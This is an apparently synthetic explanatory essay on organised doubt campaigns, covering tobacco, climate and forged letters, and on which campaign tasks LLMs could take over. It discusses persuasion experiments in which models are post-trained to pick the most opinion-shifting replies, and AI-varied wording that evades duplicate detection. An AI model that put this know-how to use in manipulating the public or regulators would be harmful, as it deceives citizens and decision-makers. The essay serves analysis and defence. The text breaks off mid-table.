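# AI-generated persuasion and organised doubt about technical risks

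## What is a doubt campaign, and which parts of it could AI take over?

A doubt campaign is an organised effort by an interested party to make the evidence of a harm look weaker, or more disputed, than it is. The best-documented examples come from the tobacco industry, because legal settlements with 46 US states opened more than 40 million pages of the industry's internal papers to the public. Such campaigns have always needed people to write the arguments, sign them and send them in. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can write and hold conversations, can now do much of the writing, but it is less clear how much of the signing and sending they can take over.

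The fight over smoking in American workplaces is an example of a doubt campaign. In April 1994 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, proposed a rule on indoor air that would have covered tobacco smoke. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses company documents to show how the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds and a public relations firm secretly built a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back. OSHA received more than 115,000 comments in its proceedings, most of them solicited by the industry. The industry also paid 13 scientists more than $156,000 for letters and manuscripts attacking a 1993 government report on secondhand smoke, as the Associated Press reported in *Tobacco industry paid thousands to scientists to criticize EPA report*. The payments included $10,000 for a single letter in the *Journal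 of the American Medical Association*, and industry lawyers edited some of the letters first.

One employee could give the same jobs to an LLM, asking for a critique of the epidemiology, a letter to a medical journal, an op-ed in the voice of a worried restaurant owner and a few thousand public comments that share no sentence. The drafts would be ready the same day and cost very little. But they would not come with two other things Reynolds was paying for, a biostatistician's reputation and a list of real organisations willing to lend their names.

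Get Government Off Our Back was a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent while serving an undisclosed sponsor. Its rallies and resolutions were astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko point out in *When Detection Fails* (2025) that the opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false, because the deception lies in the appearance of widespread support. Synthetic advocacy, a newer term, is advocacy whose text, speakers or apparent supporters come from an AI system, and a cancer charity could use it as easily as a cigarette company could.

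Honest dissenters, unlike doubt campaigners, disagree openly with a prevailing view and respond to evidence. There is usually room for such dissent. Scientists can't run experiments that expose people to suspected poisons, so the evidence on causes of disease has gaps. The Project Syndicate commentary *manufacturing scientific uncertainty* accuses tobacco companies of inventing much of the uncertainty they complained about, but it concedes that absolute certainty is rarely available. Doubt campaigns use those real gaps, which is partly why they are hard to answer.

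### Why delay is enough

The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document, which SourceWatch reproduces in *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The company described doubt as a means of "establishing a controversy", which is much easier than proving cigarettes safe. The product stays on sale while a regulator deliberates, so the seller only has to make waiting look reasonable.

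*Tobacco industry efforts to defeat the occupational safety and health administration* (Bryan-Jones and Bero, 2003) identifies five tobacco industry strategies against the OSHA rule, including keeping the scientific debate going and delaying deliberation. According to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, an industry working group for the Middle East wrote a media article around 1980 encouraging health ministers to do research in areas that "might occupy their time for a considerable period".

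OSHA withdrew its proposed rule in December 2001, more than seven years after announcing it. It is unclear how much of that delay the campaign caused. In its withdrawal notice, *Indoor Air Quality* (2001), the agency explained that many state and local governments and private employers had restricted smoking in the meantime, that the record on other indoor pollutants was thin, and that it wanted the resources for other projects. The American Cancer Society, the American Lung Association and other health groups supported the withdrawal, as EHS Today reported in *OSHA Snuffs Out Indoor Air Proposal With Support Of Anti-Smoking Groups* (2001). Apollonio and Bero think the front group helped block the rule, but they concede that company papers and press reports leave its true influence uncertain.

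### The five tasks of a campaign

Whatever the product, somebody has to get five things done:

1. Make the arguments. Bero, Montini and colleagues (2001), in *Science in Regulatory Policy Making*, coded the submissions on workplace smoking rules in two states, Maryland and Washington. Opponents commonly picked at one aspect of a study, such as whether something other than smoke could explain the illness, and left the study as a whole alone. But 61% of all the arguments, counting both sides, were not about science. They were about money, freedom, politics or procedure. An LLM can write any of these on request.
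2. Make them look scientific. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, considered research projects in 1991 whose stated objective was to "discourage adoption of a smoking ban", according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. The industry also ran an international programme of scientific consultants, which Muggli, Hurt and Blanke describe in *Science for hire*. An LLM can produce the outward form of a paper, with methods, tables and references, whether or not anyone did the study.
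3. Invent supporters. By 1995 Get Government Off Our Back listed 39 national organisations as sponsors, and at least 18 of them had received tobacco money. An LLM can write as any number of people who don't exist.
4. Deliver the material. Philip Morris sent Maryland and Washington more than 40 binders of duplicate material, 15,429 pages in all. The public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard ran a campaign of letters to newspapers for the Tobacco Institute, which edited the drafts, as SourceWatch records in *Letter writing campaigns*. The equivalent now is a stock of accounts, email addresses and completed web forms.
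5. Reach a decision-maker. Reynolds's lobbyists used the coalition to approach state legislators, who did not necessarily realise that they were dealing with the tobacco industry. One Florida senator agreed to speak at a rally after a conversation with "no mention of tobacco".

An LLM is obviously suited to the writing in this list, but less obviously suited to getting a senator onto a stage. AI will probably change some of these tasks a great deal and others hardly at all, so anyone who claims that "AI can run a doubt campaign" needs to specify which tasks they mean.

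Campaigns may gain more by using AI to write posts for real supporters than by using it to invent supporters. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda". A campaign app sends people AI-written posts adapted to each user's background and tone, and the users publish them from their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues classify influence operations by whether the account holder is a real person speaking as themselves and whether a human wrote the words. Botnets use fake accounts and machine-written words, troll farms have human writers behind fake personas, and in ordinary grass-roots action real people write their own posts. Cyborg propaganda combines real people with machine-written words. It is already sold commercially, and the paper cites reporting on a platform called LogiVote with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

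### Four things that people confuse

People who publicly debate AI and advocacy tend to conflate text that an AI wrote, text that is false, text published under a false name, and text with a hidden sponsor. A text can have any one of these features without the other three.

In 2023 the office of US congressman Jake Auchincloss announced in a press release that ChatGPT had written a speech for him. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US regulations, cites the release. Auchincloss gave the speech under his own name, with nobody hiding behind it. Many people who use an LLM to comment on a regulation are in the same position, including people who write poorly or in a second language. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness and accessibility that agencies might weight AI-written comments differently but should not exclude AI-assisted ones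 altogether.

People can make false claims without AI or an organised campaign. A bar owner who writes to a regulator, unpaid and sincere, that secondhand smoke never hurt anybody is wrong but isn't trying to deceive anyone. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods created to mislead, and use "misinformation" for those spread with harmless or unknown intentions. They add that LLMs sometimes fabricate claims without being asked to. An honest commenter who uses one can therefore file a false statement without knowing it.

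A falsely attributed comment is one filed in the name of someone who did not write or approve it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Michael Herz, who wrote in 2020 that millions of filings in the US proceeding on net neutrality (whether internet providers may favour some traffic over other traffic) appeared to be "the product of fraud". ChatGPT was released two years later. Someone who writes an accurate letter by hand and files it under a neighbour's name has still committed forgery, even if no sponsor is involved.

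The tobacco papers also include a case in which only the sponsor was hidden. In 1995 people affiliated with the groups behind Get Government Off Our Back signed op-eds that RJ Reynolds had written. The signers were real people who had agreed to sign, a human had written the text, and an opinion piece about excessive regulation needn't contain any false statements. But readers didn't know that RJ Reynolds was behind the op-eds. Disclosure can also be partial. The $10,000 letter carried a note that the Tobacco Institute had supported the analysis, but editors of some of the journals involved told reporters that they hadn't known authors were getting thousands of dollars for letters.

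The distinction matters because each problem needs its own remedy. Software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text would have flagged the congressman's speech but not the Reynolds op-eds. Fact-checking doesn't address forged signatures. Identity checks would stop the forgery but not cyborg propaganda, in which all account holders are who they claim to be. Exposing a hidden sponsor requires information about who funds and directs the campaign, and hiding the sponsor is usually the only deception a doubt campaign needs.

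### What a persuasion effect is

An LLM first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge and fluency but no particular manner. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves, for instance to make it polite or good at mathematics. This stage, called post-training, can also make it more persuasive.

Researchers measure persuasion by running an experiment much like a drug trial. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked nearly 77,000 British adults how far they agreed with political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some were randomly assigned to talk with an LLM instructed to change their minds, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. For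 example, if the people who talked to the LLM average 59 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 9 points. The comparison is needed because people's answers can change for other reasons when they answer the same question twice, and random assignment makes it likely that those reasons affect both groups about equally.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, but this training made no detectable difference. In the second, a separate model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the other person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. On freely downloadable models, the second method added 2.32 points to the shift in opinion. It raised a small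 one from roughly 6 points to roughly 9, about the level of a much larger commercial system of the time. A sponsor can download such a model and use it this way without an AI company's permission.

Persuasion studies report their results in different units, which makes the figures hard to compare. Telling the LLM to argue with facts and evidence made it "27% more persuasive" than a basic instruction, meaning an effect of 10.60 points instead of 8.34. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a five-point agreement scale and then counted everyone as either supporting a policy or not. On tuition for illegal immigrants, LLM conversations raised the share in support by about 20 percentage points over a group that watched an unrelated video, and a human-made campaign video raised it by 13.5. Under this method, someone who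 moves from neutral to mild agreement counts as a new supporter, while on a 0–100 scale the same shift might count as 10 points, which researchers then average with everyone else's. A result of 20 here and 9 on a 0–100 scale therefore doesn't show that the newer models are twice as persuasive.

Reviewers compare studies by converting their results to a common unit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, with a slight correction for small samples. If answers typically spread 25 points around the average, a 5-point difference between the groups is a g of about 0.2.

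These experiments tested only some of the effects a doubt campaign could have. Both teams measured opinions about policy, but not whether people came to see the scientific evidence as weaker or whether an official put off a decision. A campaign could delay a rule for a year by flooding an agency with objections, even if nobody changed their mind. Participants were also paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would sit through such conversations otherwise.

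### What "industrialise" would have to mean

Kunst and colleagues write that AI "industrializes" the creation and coordination of content. This may well be right, but it is too vague to test. A reasonable testable version is that campaigns using LLMs pay less per item, produce more items, repeat themselves less and employ fewer people than earlier campaigns did.

A high volume of comments is the weakest evidence of AI use. The tobacco industry solicited most of those 115,000 comments without AI, so a large number of objections in 2026 shows only that somebody is still organised. Repeated wording is more informative. Astroturfers used to face a trade-off, because high volume required templates and identical wording exposed the campaign. In *A game changer for misinformation*, Galaz, Daume and Marklund expected in 2023 that generative AI would remove this trade-off by letting small groups produce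 text as varied as human writing and so look much larger than they are. If tens of thousands of comments oppose a rule and hardly any share a sentence, either tens of thousands of people wrote their own or a smaller group used AI to vary the text.

A fair cost comparison is between items that do the same job. The 13 scientists received about $12,000 each on average, and an LLM can draft a letter for almost nothing. But the industry was paying for letters that medical journals would print over a credentialed signature. Mass comments are also cheap to produce by older methods. Galaz and colleagues note that copying and pasting a message to push a hashtag doesn't require advanced AI.

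Headcount would be the most informative of the four measures, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside because sponsors don't publish their staffing. Get Government Off Our Back needed a public relations firm, lobbyists, rally organisers and the continuing attention of Reynolds's external relations staff. The industrial claim is correct if a campaign of similar reach now needs only three people and an AI subscription. If it still needs the lobbyists and organisers, AI has reduced the cost of paperwork but left most of the staff costs unchanged.

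## How did earlier doubt campaigns work, and what held them back?

In December 1953, the heads of most big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because research linking smoking to lung cancer had reached the popular press. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* counts eight of them, with Liggett absent. They hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. Its founder, John Hill, took the job even though he had quit smoking for his health in the early 1940s.

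Hill advised the tobacco industry against flat denial. According to Brandt (2007), in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, his firm, Hill & Knowlton, considered blanket assurances of safety and personal attacks on researchers, but dismissed both as shortsighted. It also distrusted advertising, because everybody knows that advertisers are self-interested. Scientists were seen as having no stake in the answer, so Hill wanted the industry to take control of the science. His staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of the disease. Because such sceptics already existed, the firm only had to find them and give them a bigger audience.

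### The tobacco campaign

On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry ran a full-page notice, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The signatories said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", but most of the notice concerned the state of the evidence. They wrote that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". The companies promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

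Hill & Knowlton ran the tobacco industry's research committee, which sat one floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The sugar industry had already set up a research foundation to support its position in 1943, although people often describe tobacco as the original doubt campaign. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

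The firm also tried to influence press coverage. In 1954 its staff helped a writer prepare an article, "Smoke Without Fear", for *True* magazine and then sent journalists more than 350,000 reprints, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017) quotes a Hill & Knowlton executive's 1968 headline suggestions to an industry magazine: "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!"

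The Brown & Williamson memo with the line "Doubt is our product" came a year later. It proposed putting defensive editorial text into cigarette advertisements, and SourceWatch can offer only an educated guess at who wrote it. The writer considered doubt "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. In a 1972 memo to the Tobacco Institute's president, which SourceWatch also quotes, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the institute, described the previous two decades as a "holding strategy" that involved "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

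This was worse than ordinary spin because of what the companies knew. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo assessing the damage the industry might suffer from a forthcoming report by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers in the early 1960s, well before Panzer praised the industry's holding strategy.

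The campaign later turned to secondhand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris designed, called "sand in the gears", and carried out with help from a member of Congress. These tactics delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. This effect on a government timetable is easier to see than the campaign's effect on the workplace rule that OSHA withdrew.

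### The climate campaign

Oil and coal companies faced a similar problem in the late 1980s. An internal Exxon memo of 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, and in 1991 coal and utility companies had a strategy to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The researcher Geoffrey Supran cited both in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

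The most detailed plan dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed in Kyoto to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, circulated a draft to a team that included people from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several think tanks. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) argued that industry had fought the treaty on cost and "ceded the science". It said victory would be achieved when "average citizens 'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science" and media coverage reflected "balance".

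The team had survey evidence that this might work. Of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change. The planners therefore wanted to recruit and train five "independent scientists", all "new faces" without a long record in the debate. They budgeted $600,000 for media work, $300,000 for outreach to politicians and schools, and $5 million over at least two years for a Global Climate Science Data Center. The centre would be a non-profit educational foundation, initially staffed by professionals on loan from companies and associations with a stake in the issue. The planners would measure progress by opinion polls and the share of news articles questioning the science. The plan was a draft that still needed funders, so it is better evidence of what they wanted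 to do than of what they did.

Exxon had its own climate models. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate those models were. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. The researchers digitised the old graphs and compared each projected trend with the warming that followed.

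The team counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the two trends was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections of the same era. The team also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with the errors from assuming that the temperature would never change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The three projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

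In public, the company's leaders described climate projections as less reliable than its own scientists had reported. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that the projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, although a 1982 Exxon projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. The company's scientists reported uncertainty of about 21% either way, but that range never included zero warming.

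### The forged letters of 2009

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives was about to vote on a bill to cap carbon emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a coal industry group, wanted the bill changed. The coalition paid a communications firm, the Hawthorn Group, which hired another firm, Bonner & Associates, for $43,500 to collect letters from veterans', minority and older people's organisations. The contract was verbal, according to Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009).

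On their first day, a temporary employee at Bonner produced five forged letters from the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organisation. Another letter carried the logo of the American Association of University Women. The association's policy director told the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's hearing *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010) that the forger had presented a defunct branch as active, using one member's home address and the name of another member who had died. Bonner identified 12 of the 58 letters it delivered as fake, and the coalition's lawyers doubted two more.

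Bonner discovered the fraud on June 22 or 23 and told its client. The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote* reports that nobody told the members of Congress before they voted on June 26, when the bill passed by 219 votes to 212. Tom Perriello, the Virginia congressman who received the forged NAACP letters, backed the bill anyway. Bonner had confessed to a local Hispanic network, which was the first to alert his office. His staff then noticed that other letters had similar wording, and found the five NAACP letters.

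Jack Bonner blamed one rogue employee. The committee's chairman, Edward Markey, blamed "a systematic lack of oversight", and Mother Jones concluded from the firm's documents that deceptive tactics were standard procedure there. The senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, objected that both sides used such tactics. He was right that opponents of industry can fake support too. Activists called the Yes Men had just impersonated the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that it had changed its position on the same bill.

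The forged letters were about electricity prices, so they are an example of astroturfing more than of scientific doubt, but they are the closest handmade equivalent of synthetic supporters. At the contract price, Bonner's letters cost $750 each, including the forgeries, though the coalition refused to pay in the end. An LLM could write 58 letters in a few minutes without the shared phrasing that gave some of these away, but people could still have called the NAACP to check. Perriello regularly called many of the groups involved, and told the committee that it seemed "a little naive" to think those conversations wouldn't happen eventually.

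### The recurring techniques

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that other industries later adopted the tobacco industry's tactics, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* presents the same view. The overlap is clear in five techniques.

Selective citation means quoting the real studies that help your case and leaving out the rest. In a 2001 press release, ExxonMobil said that in the 1970s "people were concerned about global cooling". Some were, but a review that Supran and colleagues cite found that only about 14% of the peer-reviewed literature between 1965 and 1977 anticipated cooling. Exxon's own scientists had sided with the majority. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* found the same practice in tobacco companies' submissions on plain cigarette packs.

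Campaigners also demand a level of certainty that the evidence can't reach. The tobacco industry promoted a rule that regulators should ignore any study with a relative risk below two, meaning any study in which exposure didn't at least double the chance of disease. *The Science for Profit Model* points out that the relative risks from secondhand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. Heart disease is so common that a 30% increase in risk means many deaths. Yet the rule, which sounds like a reasonable quality standard, would have excluded these harms however many careful studies confirmed them.

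Tobacco companies also hired experts. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* lists some fees for Jean Boddewyn, an academic who wrote about advertising: a proposed $6,000 for a report of 25 to 50 pages, and $10,000 plus business-class travel for testimony in New Zealand. Boddewyn didn't disclose the connection to the tobacco industry in reports of 1983 and 1986 but acknowledged it in 1989. According to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts, supervised by American lawyers, to review the literature on secondhand smoke.

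Front groups vary in how much they hide. The companies behind the 1954 research committee signed its announcement, so readers knew who paid for it but not that a public relations firm would run it. API's proposed data centre would have hidden more by presenting itself as an educational foundation and "a sound scientific alternative" to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

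The last technique is the appeal to balance. Journalists are supposed to report both sides of a dispute, so a campaign that supplies a second side gets more coverage than its scientific support warrants. The API planners wanted such coverage. They complained that most news stories no longer treated warming as a theory "over which reasonable scientists could differ", a phrase they took from an environmentalist who was celebrating the change.

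### Is the standard account fair?

ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler accused critics of "recasting well-intended, internal policy debates as an attempted company disinformation campaign", in a statement that Common Dreams printed. He also said the company's climate research had led to more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed (Fortune, 2023).

The second point has some force. Five of the 12 documents containing Exxon's projections were published papers, including every one dated after 1985, so the company was not keeping those models secret. Yet its chief executives went on calling such models speculation. The evidence therefore supports the charge that Exxon contradicted its own scientists better than the charge that it hid their work.

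Critics also point out that the historians are not neutral. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which they disclose. Brandt confirmed in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt* that the US government had retained him as an expert witness against Philip Morris. Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist commissioned by Exxon, attacked an earlier study of the company's documents. Supran and Oreskes had classified those documents themselves, with a graduate student, and so knew what they hoped to find. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* quotes her critique. The complaint about that method is fair, but it matters much less for the 2023 projections, which anyone can check against a temperature record. It matters more for the public statements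 set beside them, which were picked as illustrations rather than sampled at random.

ExxonMobil has also won in court. A New York judge rejected the state attorney general's claim that it had misled investors about climate risk (company statement in Fuels Market News, *ExxonMobil issued the following statement in response to the verdict*). It won a related securities trial in 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line*). Both cases were about what the company told shareholders, so neither settles whether it misled the public about the science.

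A different objection is that historians overstate how much the campaigns delayed action. British governments were slow to act on smoking in the 1950s, and *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* lists several reasons that didn't depend on industry deceit. The epidemiology was still changing, ministers feared creating pressure over air pollution, health education cost money, and many voters smoked.

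Tobacco companies have given their own version of this history in court, which the Stanford historian Robert Proctor summarised as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). This version blames smokers for their own cancers. The 1969 memo gives it a little support, since its author assumed that the public had already absorbed a "body of fact", but the memo also shows the company trying to weaken that knowledge.

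The charge that historians mistake lobbying for deceit is partly right. Most of what the API planners proposed, such as op-eds, briefings and advertisements, is what any trade association does. Some of the planners may have sincerely believed that the science was weak, and there was real uncertainty about future warming. The case for deceit is strongest where private documents contradict public statements or where somebody hid the sponsor. It is therefore very strong for tobacco, fairly strong for Exxon and weaker for several of the other groups involved in the API planning.

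### What held the campaigns back

Money was the first constraint, because sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive. The European Environment Agency expects corporations to dominate such work for that reason. LLMs make the writing cheaper, but writing was a small part of the cost. In the API plan, the whole media programme, including recruiting and training scientists, accounted for about a tenth of the itemised $5.9 million, excluding paid advertising. Most of the rest was for an institution with staff, an advisory board and research contracts. AI probably makes a bigger difference to groups that could never have afforded a campaign than to an oil company.

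Earlier campaigns had more trouble finding credible experts than finding money. Hill's staff had to search for sceptics in 1953, and in 1998 the API planners were looking for five new experts. An LLM could ease this shortage slightly by helping one willing scientist publish far more letters and articles. A campaign could also invent experts, but a reporter can check whether a professor exists.

Earlier campaigns were limited by their repeated wording, and AI loosens this limit more than any other. Once Perriello's staff had confirmed one forged letter, they could start finding others by looking for similar wording, a method that fails when every letter is different.

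Lawyers restrained the tobacco companies' public relations. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) describes attorneys as "the final censor on industry efforts" and links this to the many public relations ideas that the companies held back. But the lawyers did little to promote candour, since they also helped choose which research the industry funded, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995). A company with assets can still be sued over a false statement drafted by AI, so AI does little to weaken this legal restraint, except for anonymous operators who have nothing to lose.

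Finally, leaks and surviving documents exposed the campaigns. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, stole the Yeaman memo and other documents. They reached Congress, and a source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent a set to the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry (1995)* introduced the first studies based on them, more than 40 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the 1998 settlement, which opened many more of the industry's papers, also dissolved three of its research and lobbying bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee, and that a 2006 ruling barred US companies from rebuilding them. The API plan became public much sooner. The draft was dated April 3, 1998, and by April 27 a member of the House was denouncing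 it, according to the Congressional Record (1998).

AI could weaken this limit considerably, because a campaign would need fewer ghostwriters, temps and account managers who might copy the files. But someone still has to write instructions for the LLM, and these can be more explicit than anything an executive would once have put in a memo. A commercial AI provider may keep records that a court can demand, but if the campaign runs a downloaded model on its own computers, a few people can delete everything.

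## Why can a small amount of organised doubt change beliefs and decisions?

Hill & Knowlton's search for real sceptics could have worked even on officials who weighed evidence sensibly and read the few dissenting studies alongside the many that disagreed with them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that a campaigner who passes on only honest results can leave such officials nearly certain of something false.

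### How honest results can mislead

The scientists in the model choose between two options, A and B, which might be an old treatment and a new one. They all know that A works half the time. B is slightly better, but at the start they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist begins with a random level of confidence in B. In every round, the scientists who think B is probably better try it a set number of times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. The rest use A, which produces no new evidence about B. The rounds continue until all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better or all of them choose A.

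Policymakers in the model do no research. They start sceptical, with between 0 and 50% confidence in B, and listen to some or all of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result but forwards to the policymakers only those in which B did badly. The tobacco industry's research committee did something similar in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

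Everyone in the model updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Suppose B works either 60% of the time or 40% of the time. A success is then 1.5 times as likely if B is the better option, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is the worse one, so:

new odds on B = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

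A ten-trial study with six successes and four failures multiplies the odds of B by 1.5², or 2.25, which would raise someone's confidence in B from 50% to 69%. A study with four successes and six failures would instead lower it from 50% to 31%.

Suppose that B really works 60% of the time and that scientists run 100 studies of ten trials each. On average, about 63 studies will show more successes than failures, 20 will show a tie, and 17 will show more failures than successes. Those 17 results can arise through bad luck, without anyone making a mistake. If each study had 100 trials, only about 2 in 100 studies would show more failures than successes.

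A reader of all 100 ten-trial studies will see B succeed in about 600 of 1,000 trials. But someone who reads only the 17 unlucky ones will see about 61 successes in 170 trials, or 36%, and conclude that B is worse than tossing a coin. Even three accurately reported studies with four successes each are enough to lower a reader's confidence in B from 50% to 8%.

### When the propagandist wins

Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and excluded those in which the scientists reached the wrong answer. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became almost sure of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs were usually accurate and lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

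The researchers describe the process as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists' evidence tends to raise a policymaker's confidence in B, and the propagandist's selection tends to lower it. If 20 scientists each test B in a ten-trial study, they will produce an average of 3.3 unlucky results per round, which together contain about nine more failures than successes. An ordinary scientist's study contains, on average, two more successes than failures. So a policymaker has to hear directly from about five of the 20 scientists to offset the propagandist's selection.

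For this reason, more science can make policymakers' beliefs worse. If the number of scientists doubles to 40 and the policymaker still hears from only five of them, the propagandist has twice as many unlucky results to forward. Larger studies are a much better defence. With 100 trials per study, all the propagandist's unlucky results together shift the policymaker's beliefs less than a tenth as much as one ordinary study does. A bigger difference between A and B also helps, because it makes unlucky results rarer.

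Slow agreement among scientists can also help the propagandist. In earlier work on such networks, scientists who shared results with fewer colleagues were often less likely to settle on a wrong theory too early. But they also took longer to agree, and if the propagandist is influencing policymakers more than the scientists are, every extra round of debate takes the policymakers further from the truth.

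Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist a research budget, which was best spent on the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 trials, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the roughly 400 failures, so that B would appear never to work. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave the propagandist nothing to publish. Sharing other people's unlucky results was often more effective than paying for new ones, and is cheaper and less risky. Outright fraud is riskier still, and Weatherall and colleagues think it is usually unnecessary.

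A campaign can also fund good research that happens to be useful to it. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The industry valued this work because another cause of lung cancer made it easier to cast doubt on the evidence against cigarettes.

The model can't prove that tobacco companies changed anyone's mind, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They think it strengthens the historical case by showing that the strategy could work even without the other things that slowed action on smoking, such as political donations and doctors' own smoking habits.

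A more serious problem is that the model's policymakers treat a forwarded study as if it had arrived by chance. An official who knew that 20 studies existed, and who received three unfavourable ones from a cigarette company, could reason differently. If B works 60% of the time, about three of the 20 studies should be unfavourable. If B works only 40% of the time, about 13 should be, and the company would presumably have sent them all. The official should therefore treat receiving only three as evidence for B. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for filtered evidence, but leave this for later work. To adjust, policymakers must know how many studies there are and suspect the sender, and companies use front groups to prevent that suspicion.

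### What AI adds to the model

Weatherall and colleagues did not model AI, so what follows is an inference from their work. An LLM that writes about existing studies adds no evidence about whether B works, but it can search a large literature for the unlucky results and restate each of them many times, as a letter, a blog post, a public comment or a summary for a legislator. The repetition has no effect if the reader recognises that the restatements describe the same study, but the formula above shows how quickly a reader who counts them as separate studies can be misled.

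An official might start at 50% confidence and see four ordinary studies with six successes in ten trials each, and three unlucky ones with four in ten each.

| What the official counts | Successes minus failures | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|
| The four ordinary studies only | +8 | 96% |
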